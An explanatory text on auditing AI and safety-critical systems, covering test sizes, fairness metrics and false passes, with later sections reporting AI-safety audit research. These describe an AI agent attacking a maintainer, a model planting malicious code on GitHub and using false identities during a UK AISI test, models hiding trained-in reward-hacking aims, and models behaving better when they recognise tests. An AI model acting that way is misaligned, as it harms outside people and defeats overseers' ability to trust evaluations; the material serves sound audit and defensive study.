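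The team should record the pass mark before anyone sees the results. A team that has already seen a result of 47% can easily find reasons to justify a mark of 45%. The record should also fix the measure, the alarm threshold, the number of cases and the rules for excluding a case, since changing any of these later can turn a failure into a pass.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, choose the threshold after testing software that estimates customers' ages at a self-checkout. They set it just above the highest age that the software gave any under-age person in the test, so every system passes, and then measure how many adults the software would stop unnecessarily. In a simulation with 60 under-age customers, the threshold was 23.4 years. With 600, it was 26.9, because the software badly overestimated one person's age. They acknowledge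 that choosing the threshold after the test could make a system look more reliable than a threshold fixed in advance would.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. It gets one case right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who allows no failures wants a system with an unacceptable failure rate to have only a small chance, *α*, of passing by luck:

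(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *α*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(*α*). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05. If the failure rate must be below 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the test needs 59 cases. Nuclear engineers commonly run a reactor simulation 59 times and take the worst result as a cautious limit, according to Hallee and Metzroth (2017) in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*.

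If the auditor allows one failure, the chance of a lucky pass also includes all the ways of failing exactly once:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ *α*

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The first column is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. "95% confidence" means that a system that fails in 5% of cases or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be good.

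The 93-case test, which allows one failure, is as strict with bad systems as the 59-case test, which allows none, but it rejects fewer good ones. A model that fails in only 1% of cases, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45% chance of failing the 59-case test and a 24% chance of failing the 93-case test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests planning for a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit. With a limit of 1%, its method calls for about 770 cases and allows three failures.

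The auditor has to choose between the tests beforehand. Suppose the team starts with 59 cases, has one failure and then asks to continue to 93. A system with a 5% failure rate now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

### Missed sepsis and small groups

Only infants who have sepsis provide evidence on whether a model meets a limit on missed sepsis, so adding healthy infants would not help. *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* used records from 2008 to 2019, which contained 292 infants with sepsis, or about 24 a year.

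The hospital also has to define a miss. If a miss means no alarm before doctors suspect sepsis, a model that catches 47% has no realistic chance of meeting a 5% limit. The limit makes more sense for the ward as a whole. Suppose the hospital requires that doctors and the alarm together lead to late treatment in fewer than 5% of cases. The ward could show this by treating 59 infants in a row on time, which would take about two and a half years. A 1% limit would require 299 infants in a row, more than the 12 years of records contain, and a 0.1% limit would take more than 120 years.

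The 60% mark for early alarms needs a similar calculation. If the model catches 60 of 100 infants, its true rate could easily be 55%. It has to catch at least 69 for the team to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 60%. The team could instead accept 60, but it should say that this estimate has no margin for chance.

Small groups are a bigger problem, because each group should have to pass separately, even if the ward as a whole passes. Suppose the ward treats all 59 infants in time, and five of them were born before 26 weeks. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% in this group. A separate 59-case test for these infants would take almost 29 years if cases kept occurring at the same rate. The hospital could pool its cases with those of other hospitals that have similar monitors and routines. If it can't, the auditor should record that the evidence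 is insufficient for this group, and the accountable manager has to decide whether to use the alarm for these infants at all.

### What the count assumes

The formula treats the cases as independent. Sixty hourly readings from one infant are not 60 independent cases, because whatever causes the first miss will probably cause the next. Misses may also be related among infants from the same outbreak or on the same faulty monitor. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a theorem for checking how much confidence in a result remains if the tests were related. A simpler precaution for the hospital is to count infants rather than readings and include infants from many months.

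Whether a model passes can also depend on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated a widely used model in two ways. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. When they counted every prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were right, which means 24 false alerts for each true one. The second result will matter more to a doctor who has to answer the alerts.

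The test cases must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system, in the same proportions. Otherwise the test measures the failure rate under different conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that teams often have a collection of old test cases that doesn't match the conditions of use. Easy cases are a particular danger because they inflate the score. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues left young children out of their test for this reason, since software rarely mistakes them for adults.

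A large test set does not remove these problems. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 images. The calculation is valid only if the test set is of perfect quality and representative of public streets in Germany. If 50,000 of the images came from one sunny afternoon in Munich, the calculation would give the same result, but that result would not support a conclusion about German streets in general.

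Finally, the count starts again from zero after retraining, because the new version's failure rate is unknown.

### Outcomes too rare to count

Counting accidents is not a practical way to show that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, its developer would need to test it for about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. One fatal accident would raise the distance to about 1.2 billion kilometres, and a major software update could require the developer to start the count again.

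Collecting enough evidence is harder for a general-purpose model. To rule out a disaster rate of one in ten million requests, the developer would need to run about 30 million test requests without a disaster. Those requests would also have to resemble real use, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. The auditor therefore has to argue from causes, safeguards and safety margins.

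Evidence about causes concerns the steps that lead to the outcome. Infant deaths are too rare to count, but the software may use old readings several times a month, usually while the infant is healthy. The team can learn from each of these events how a late diagnosis could happen. Engineers can also create the dangerous condition deliberately, then adjust the results for how often it really occurs. Suppose the monitor feed drops out once in 1,000 hours, and the system fails to warn staff in 2 of 100 simulated dropouts. The estimated rate of dropouts without a warning is then 2 in 100,000 hours. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes this kind of weighted sampling and ways to measure how much of the range of possible disturbances the tests have covered, but neither helps with a cause that nobody has thought of.

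Safeguards are easier to test than disasters because engineers can trigger a safeguard at will, without waiting for an accident. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, assessors used a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands for the system that shuts down the reactor. By the formula above, showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this target takes about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

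Adding a second safeguard can greatly reduce the calculated failure rate. If each safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million, and the team needs only 2,995 tests of each. But if both depend on a power supply that is down for one demand in 2,000, they will fail together at least that often, which is 500 times the calculated rate. The auditor should therefore look hardest for what the safeguards share, such as a sensor, a tired nurse, a supplier or a training dataset.

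A margin is the distance between a result and the limit. The sepsis criteria require the message "no current score" to appear within three minutes in all 20 trials. Passing all 20 is weak evidence on its own, because it rules out only failure rates above about 14%. But the evidence is quite strong if the message appeared after 40 seconds every time and an engineer can show in the code that a timer triggers it. Twenty messages at two minutes and 55 seconds would also pass, but the five-second margin would be worryingly small.

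This kind of argument is less certain than a count because it depends on the team's understanding of the system. It works well for a timer, but developers of a large language model often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. They therefore have much less evidence about causes and rely more on safeguards outside the model.

### The COMPAS dispute

More data cannot settle which measure to use. ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites an analysis of the same dataset, done with the auditing tool AVOIR, that supported each side's claim under that side's own definition of fairness.

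An invented example shows how this can happen.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk label | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk label and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High-risk label but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label) | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| False discovery rate (share of high-risk labels that are wrong) | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 200 = 40% |

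By the false discovery rate the tool treats both groups equally. By the false positive rate, an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label. Neither side has made an arithmetical mistake. If *r* is the share of a group that reoffends, the two rates are connected:

false positive rate = share of reoffenders caught × *r* / (1 − *r*) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)

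The tool catches 60% of reoffenders in both groups and its labels are wrong equally often in both, but *r* differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. They would be equal only if the tool made no false accusations or caught nobody. Collecting ten times as many cases would only make both verdicts more certain.

The auditor therefore needs to know which loss the criterion is meant to prevent. If the loss is that a court detains someone who would not have reoffended, the false positive rate is the closer measure. If it is that a judge misreads a score for some groups because the same score means different things for different groups, the false discovery rate is more relevant. The choice is partly moral and belongs to courts and legislators, with defendants' representatives involved, rather than to Northpointe or an auditor. They should make it before the audit, or each side will pick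 the measure that suits it.

### Auditing as the monitoring of constraints

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a property the system must keep, such as a limit on the difference in missed cases between boys and girls. The auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that the system is violating the constraint, and someone intervenes if the risk gets too high. Developers then use the results to improve the model.

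For the sepsis model, the constraint might be a difference of at most ten percentage points. After six months, the estimate could be eight points, with a plausible range from −12 to 28. An auditor who looked only at the estimate would record a pass. Under the proposal, the auditor would record the result as inconclusive, which is more honest and shows the hospital that it needs to collect more cases.

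One of the methods they recommend, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Developers use held-out data to make the set just large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 95% of the time. An auditor can then check whether the sets are equally reliable, or equally useful, for different groups. The method doesn't require a particular statistical distribution, but in the pipeline the paper shows, the audit data must be exchangeable with the earlier data, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no difference. The changes that monitoring is meant to catch, such as a new type of monitor or a change in the ward's patients, could break this condition.

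The paper acknowledges several other gaps. Fairness has some measurable definitions, but much work on AI safety still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it, so there may be no constraint to monitor. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs may arrive late or never. There are no good benchmarks for how people and AI work together, and if one AI model audits another, someone has to audit the auditing model too. The proposal sets out a direction but has not been tried on a real system, and it mainly concerns systems already in use. Its most useful contribution during development is reporting a range and allowing "undecided" as a result.

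Vadlamani and colleagues count an audit as successful if developers use its results to produce a model that passes. This aim is sensible but can go badly wrong if the model is reassessed with the same test.

### How repeated testing produces false passes

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each of which really misses 5% of cases, and tests each on 59 new infants. One version has only a 4.8% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

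1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰ ≈ 63%

If the team reports only the successful version, the audit file contains a real test with no failures but a false conclusion. Even with a good simulation, a team can rerun it and report only a passing result. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) drew four random samples of 100 results from the same distribution and calculated an upper limit from each, getting about 33, 38, 36 and 53. If the safety limit had been 40, three samples would have passed and one would have failed, and an engineer who drew the failing sample could have passed by drawing another.

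Using the same 59 infants every time is usually worse. A model that misses 10% of cases would fail on about six of the 59. If the developers study those six and adjust the model until it catches them, it will pass a repeat test with no failures. But it may still miss close to 10% of new infants, because the developers have taught it about these six. Keeping whichever changes improve the test score has the same effect more slowly, even if nobody intends to cheat.

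The best protection is a sealed test set, which the auditor keeps and uses once for the final decision. Developers can use other data as often as they like. If the model fails, the next attempt needs new test cases, although the old ones can still serve as an extra check that the fault has not come back. The log should list every attempt, including those stopped early.

When new cases are available, the auditor can also make each attempt stricter. To keep the chance of a false pass across 20 attempts to at most 5%, the auditor can allow each attempt only a 0.25% chance, which raises the required number of cases from 59 to 117. This correction doesn't work on a test set that the developers have already learned from.

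With 24 cases of sepsis a year, a ward would take too long to collect new test sets for 20 attempts. The team should do most of its experiments on training data and save the sealed test set for a version it would be willing to use.

### Weighing different kinds of evidence

Many criteria have no failure rate to calculate. Suppose a criterion requires a doctor to examine the infant within 15 minutes of an alarm. The auditor could collect five kinds of evidence.

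| Evidence | What it is good for | How it can mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the team planned, and when | Staff may not follow the protocol, or someone may have written it for the audit | Compare the file's history with the date of the decision |
| Interviews | Reasons, shortcuts and problems that nobody wrote down | People forget, or protect themselves and their colleagues | Talk to the night nurses without their manager |
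| Logs | What the software did and at what time | The log may show that an alarm went out, but not that anyone heard it | Trigger an alarm and look for it in the log |
| Repeated tests | Whether a result recurs under known conditions | The conditions may be easier than those on the ward | Use the ward's own equipment at a busy time |
| Direct observation | What people actually do | Staff may be more careful in front of an auditor, and a visit covers only a few hours | Visit more than once, including at night |

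The auditor can weigh a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be to exist if the hospital did not meet the criterion. A signed protocol would probably exist either way, so it is weak evidence. A complete log of examination times that staff cannot edit would be much stronger evidence. Three reports that copy their figure from the same spreadsheet count as one piece of evidence.

Contradictions between sources are often the most informative evidence. The log might show that staff acknowledged 98% of alarms within a minute, while the nurses explain that whoever is nearest presses the button to stop the noise. Both can be true, because the log measures only how quickly someone silences the alarm. An auditor who averaged the two sources, or trusted the log because it has numbers, would miss this. The auditor has to watch a few shifts to find out when a doctor arrives.

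The report should also state how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when any of those conditions no longer holds. A finding on the sepsis alarm might hold only for the tested version, on the current monitors, while doctors remain free to ignore the alarm.

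Missing evidence needs its own entry, in which the auditor records what they asked for, whom they asked and when, why it is missing, what they used instead and how the gap affects the finding. If the team never ran a test that the criteria require, that is a nonconformity. If a server fault destroyed the log, the team may be able to repeat the test. If the company has the evidence but won't show it, the report should say so plainly, without guessing at the contents.

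An entry might read: "On 3 March the auditor asked the monitor engineer for the February alarm log. The engineer replied that the server had kept only the last seven days. The auditor observed two night shifts instead, with four alarms. Response time: not determined." The words "not determined" matter because a blank cell in a results table can easily become a pass when someone copies it into a summary. Four prompt responses on two nights are too few to determine the response time, so the alarm should stay off until the ward has kept a full log and the auditor has read it.

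## Searching for effects the hazard analysis missed

A team can set pass marks only for the hazards it has listed. Suppose the sepsis model has met all its criteria in shadow mode, but a nurse reading the alarm log notices that false alarms cluster on Tuesdays, when an eye specialist examines the preterm infants. The examination is stressful enough to disturb their heart rate and oxygen saturation, and the model responds as it would to an infection. This example is invented, but neither the published hazard analysis nor the criteria drawn from it gives a reason to sort alarms by day of the week.

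### Why passing every criterion says little about the list

Passing a criterion is evidence only about the hazard it covers. If the sepsis system passed on all 13 published hazards, the audit file would look the same whether the system had 13 hazards or 40. The auditor can check that every listed hazard has a criterion, but the same few people probably wrote both lists, so a hazard missing from one is likely missing from the other.

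Two teams that analyse the system separately can at least get a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 25 hazards, which leaves about five that nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams don't think alike. Engineers tend to overlook the same hazards, so five is probably too low.

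Even a rough estimate is impossible for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses. Anthropic describes a case where a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to make him reverse the decision. A team analysing a coding assistant in advance might have listed faulty code, leaked passwords and deleted files, but would probably not have listed a personal attack on a maintainer.

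Hazards also arise from how parts interact, even when each part has passed its own checks. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review of how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. The paper cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assess the model and only 3% assess the full system. An auditor working through a list of such measures will rarely check how the parts interact.

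### Open-ended methods

In exploratory testing, a person uses the system without a script and decides what to try next based on each result. A session might last 90 minutes with a loose theme, such as "what happens to the score when staff handle the infant". The tester writes down anything odd, whether or not it breaks a criterion. This is a good way to find faults that a scripted test would miss, but not rare faults or harm that builds up over months. Testers also seldom report what they regard as normal. A ward nurse and a complete outsider will notice different things, so it is worth having both.

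Inspecting the training data can reveal a problem before the model shows it. On the sepsis project, an auditor could read 50 infants' records in full with a nurse who knows how the ward keeps them. The nurse might point out that the records don't mention eye examinations, so the developers had no way to account for them. Nobody can read all the data behind a large language model, so auditors have to search by topic or look for examples that resemble a strange output. They will miss effects that no single example contains, such as when a thousand harmless ratings together teach a model to flatter people.

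How an auditor examines a model's internals depends on the model. The sepsis model's weights would show that sudden drops in oxygen raise the score, though not that an eye examination causes the drops. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can interpret them one by one. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into many components that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. An auditor may find that a component for flattery is active in conversations about medicine and decide to examine those conversations. However, the theme is somebody's guess at what the component does, and a model can process the idea of deceit without deceiving anyone.

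AI agents can probe another model far faster than people can. The auditor gives the agent a starting situation, the agent plays it out in a long conversation with the model being audited, and a separate model scores the transcript. This method is well suited to finding behaviour that appears only after many turns. The starting situations and the scoring still depend on what somebody thought was worth looking for, so even a wide search can miss effects that nobody considered.

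The remaining method is to let a few people use the system. A small trial release exposes it to users' actual habits, equipment and impatience, which testers find hard to imitate. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use by staff. A trial puts people at risk from any faults in the system, so it needs few participants, someone monitoring it and a quick way to stop it. It will also miss rare harm. For example, a trial with twenty infants on one ward can reveal that nurses silence the alarm during feeding, but not what happens once in 5,000 stays.

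An auditor can't require a team to find unexpected effects, but can set a criterion for the search. The criterion could be: "People who took no part in the hazard analysis spent at least 40 hours on exploratory testing, and the log contains the theme of each session and every result they could not explain." If the log contained no unexplained results after 40 hours, the auditor would have some reason to doubt it.

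### The hidden-objectives experiment

Such searches are hard to evaluate on an ordinary model because nobody knows what there is to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, avoided this problem by training a flaw into a model and asking teams who knew nothing about the flaw to investigate the model.

The flaw concerned reward models, which score answers during later training so that developers can push a language model towards answers with high scores. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on made-up documents describing these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents. This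 suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model. Three of them could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find it.

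The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to draw out odd behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The data were especially valuable because they contained the invented documents. Chocolate in an unlikely recipe seems like an isolated oddity until an auditor finds a document claiming that reward models give higher scores for it. The auditor can then look for the other 51 oddities.

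The three teams with access to the training data succeeded and the one without it failed. This is a good argument for giving auditors access, but it is not conclusive, because the one team might have failed anyway. A flaw that arose by accident would probably not come with documents describing it. The teams also had strong reason to expect that something was wrong with the model. They had no sound model to examine alongside it, so the experiment can't show how often they would have reported a flaw in a model that had none.

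### Auditing agents and collections of flawed models

Human audits of this kind take days. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes three AI agents that do parts of the work. One holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Another writes new tests, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to measure, so about one in eight would mislead an auditor who used them without reading them.

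The remaining agent investigates a model much as the human teams did. It solved the hidden-objectives game in 13% of attempts, according to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. Auditors can easily rerun the agent, but in a real audit they wouldn't know which attempt had reached the right answer.

Because a single flawed model is a narrow basis for comparing methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations displaying it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using a weaker and a stronger method. An investigating agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let the agent chat with the model, and most included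 one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many varied openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many answers, and the model continues them | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent, Petri, from its standard starting situations | 30.9% |
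| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the benefit seems to come from trying many different prompts. Tools that read or alter the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

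The AuditBench agent did not have the training data and was not very good at using what it had. That may be why its result looks like the opposite of the hidden-objectives result, in which the team without access to the internals failed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could turn up the right evidence, the agent could still fail because it hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. Their investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

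The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained with documents, but it lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting the flaw. A developer who validated an auditing method only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

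The success rates also don't account for false alarms. The agent submits ten guesses, and the attempt counts as a success if any of them is right. A success may therefore include nine wrong guesses, each of which a real audit team would have to investigate. All 56 models have a flaw, so the collection can't test whether the agent would recognize a model without one.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent examined three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly. With only two harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

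Planted flaws differ from natural ones, and building larger collections of them won't remove the difference. Somebody knows what a planted flaw is and can describe it briefly, whereas a natural flaw may have no neat description and may appear only in particular circumstances, such as after an agent has failed at a task for hours. Before July 2026, Anthropic had tested the behaviour of its model Mythos 5 and rated it "roughly comparable" to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. An accident during somebody else's test then revealed a situation in which the two models differed greatly.

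### The UK test incident

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of how well seven models could break into computer networks. The models had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI ran the challenge 122 times. AISI left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous actions. Both choices were common practice.

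In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and decided to place malicious code in a project there for the machine to download. The project's owners had nothing to do with the test. When an outside developer warned them that the code was malicious, the model used a false identity to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the change.

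AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Its security team stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual network traffic on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened.

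An audit test can therefore harm people outside the test, so it needs its own hazard analysis. In STPA terms, the testers are the controller and the model is the controlled process. The table lists three unsafe control actions alongside AISI's response. The criteria are illustrative.

| Unsafe control action by the testers | AISI's response | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| They give the model open internet access when it can act against strangers | Finer network controls, with internet access only if someone justifies it | Before each series, an engineer tries to reach ten outside addresses that are not on the approved list from the test machine, and all ten attempts fail |
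| They don't stop a run when the model leaves the permitted area | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run | In a drill, the monitor halts a harmless forbidden action within one minute |
| They start a run that the model can't complete by permitted means | Checks that the intended route works | A person or program has solved the task under the exact instructions the model will receive |

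Although such a table is easy to draw up afterwards, AISI had already considered the risk of internet access for earlier models and judged it acceptable. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The hazard analysis of a test should be reopened for each new model, even if nothing else about the test has changed. Correct instructions would not have been enough either, because in some runs the model acted in the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

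### What the replays showed

AISI and Anthropic both replayed the incident in simulations without internet access to investigate it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report AISI's results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly after about four such edits, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

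According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replayed the run from several points. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the edited record made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects that the model rarely stopped because of a kind of "momentum".

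The two sets of results fit together quite well, since a thought about harm made a large difference before the model had committed to a plan and very little afterwards. For an auditor, this means that a model's answers to questions about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do several hours into a difficult task. A safeguard outside the model, such as a blocked connection, is therefore a better criterion than a reminder in its instructions.

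Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons the model gave. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid arguments they found were for the target being simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task, but they lack the information about the model's training needed to confirm it.

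Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen such manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. Anthropic considered the model's overreach somewhat less serious than in another case, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made those methods almost certain to fail. It also said the safeguards on its publicly released model would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

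The findings of both investigations call for caution. Each organisation was examining its own product or test, and the nonprofit evaluator METR is to review the incident independently. Both investigations relied on simulated replies from the outside world and on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate may be higher, but the gap between it and Mythos 5 is still very large for two models that had looked roughly comparable.

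Anthropic's newer models were among those with the lowest rates, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the test.

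When a model recognises a test, the result can overstate or understate the danger. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results its tools returned were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. If a model realises instead that the test is about its conduct, it may behave better than usual. The test then understates the danger, which is the worse error for an auditor because the model appears to pass.

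Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 20% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in

(1 − 0.9) × 20% = 2%

of their cases. The model would then have a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a fault, although it misbehaves in one real case out of five. An auditor could correct for this if the recognition rate were known, but it is hard to measure. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but written reasoning could also miss many cases of recognition. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists the possibility that recognition is more common than it believes among the limitations of its assessment.

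Even without any recognition, a low rate isn't always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 challenges, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly gave up because the attack was out of bounds or harmful. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles.

Alongside each result, the auditor should therefore report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and should look separately at the runs without such signs. Records of monitored everyday use are a valuable comparison because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. If a model recognises most tests and there are no such records, "not determined" is a more accurate finding than a pass. By contrast, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote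 that its surroundings were simulated. Such statements can be false, as in the July incident, when Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

### From a surprise to a new criterion

When a test produces an unexpected result, somebody should save the exact version, inputs, settings and logs before an engineer changes anything, then try to reproduce the result. This can take many attempts with a language model, because the same input doesn't always produce the same output. If the behaviour could hurt someone, the attempts should be made in a closed simulation. A result that nobody can reproduce should stay on record as unexplained, because a fault that appears once in 200 runs usually won't appear in the next 20.

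The team then looks for the cause, preferably by changing one thing at a time, as both organisations did in their replays. On the sepsis ward, a technician might also adjust the monitors on Tuesdays. The team can look at weeks when a public holiday moved the eye examinations to Wednesday. If the false alarms also moved to Wednesday, the technician's adjustments did not cause them.

The team then adds the result to the hazard log, the maintained record of every hazard and its current status. An entry for the invented example might look like this:

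| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazards | C2, wrong diagnosis of sepsis. Also C3, late diagnosis, if doctors learn to dismiss alarms on Tuesdays |
| Discovery | A nurse's review of the alarm log in the ninth week of shadow mode |
| Cause | The model can't distinguish the effects of a stressful examination from those of an infection |
| Evidence | In a replay of two years of records, false alarms were three times as frequent in the 12 hours after an eye examination. They moved with the examination in holiday weeks |
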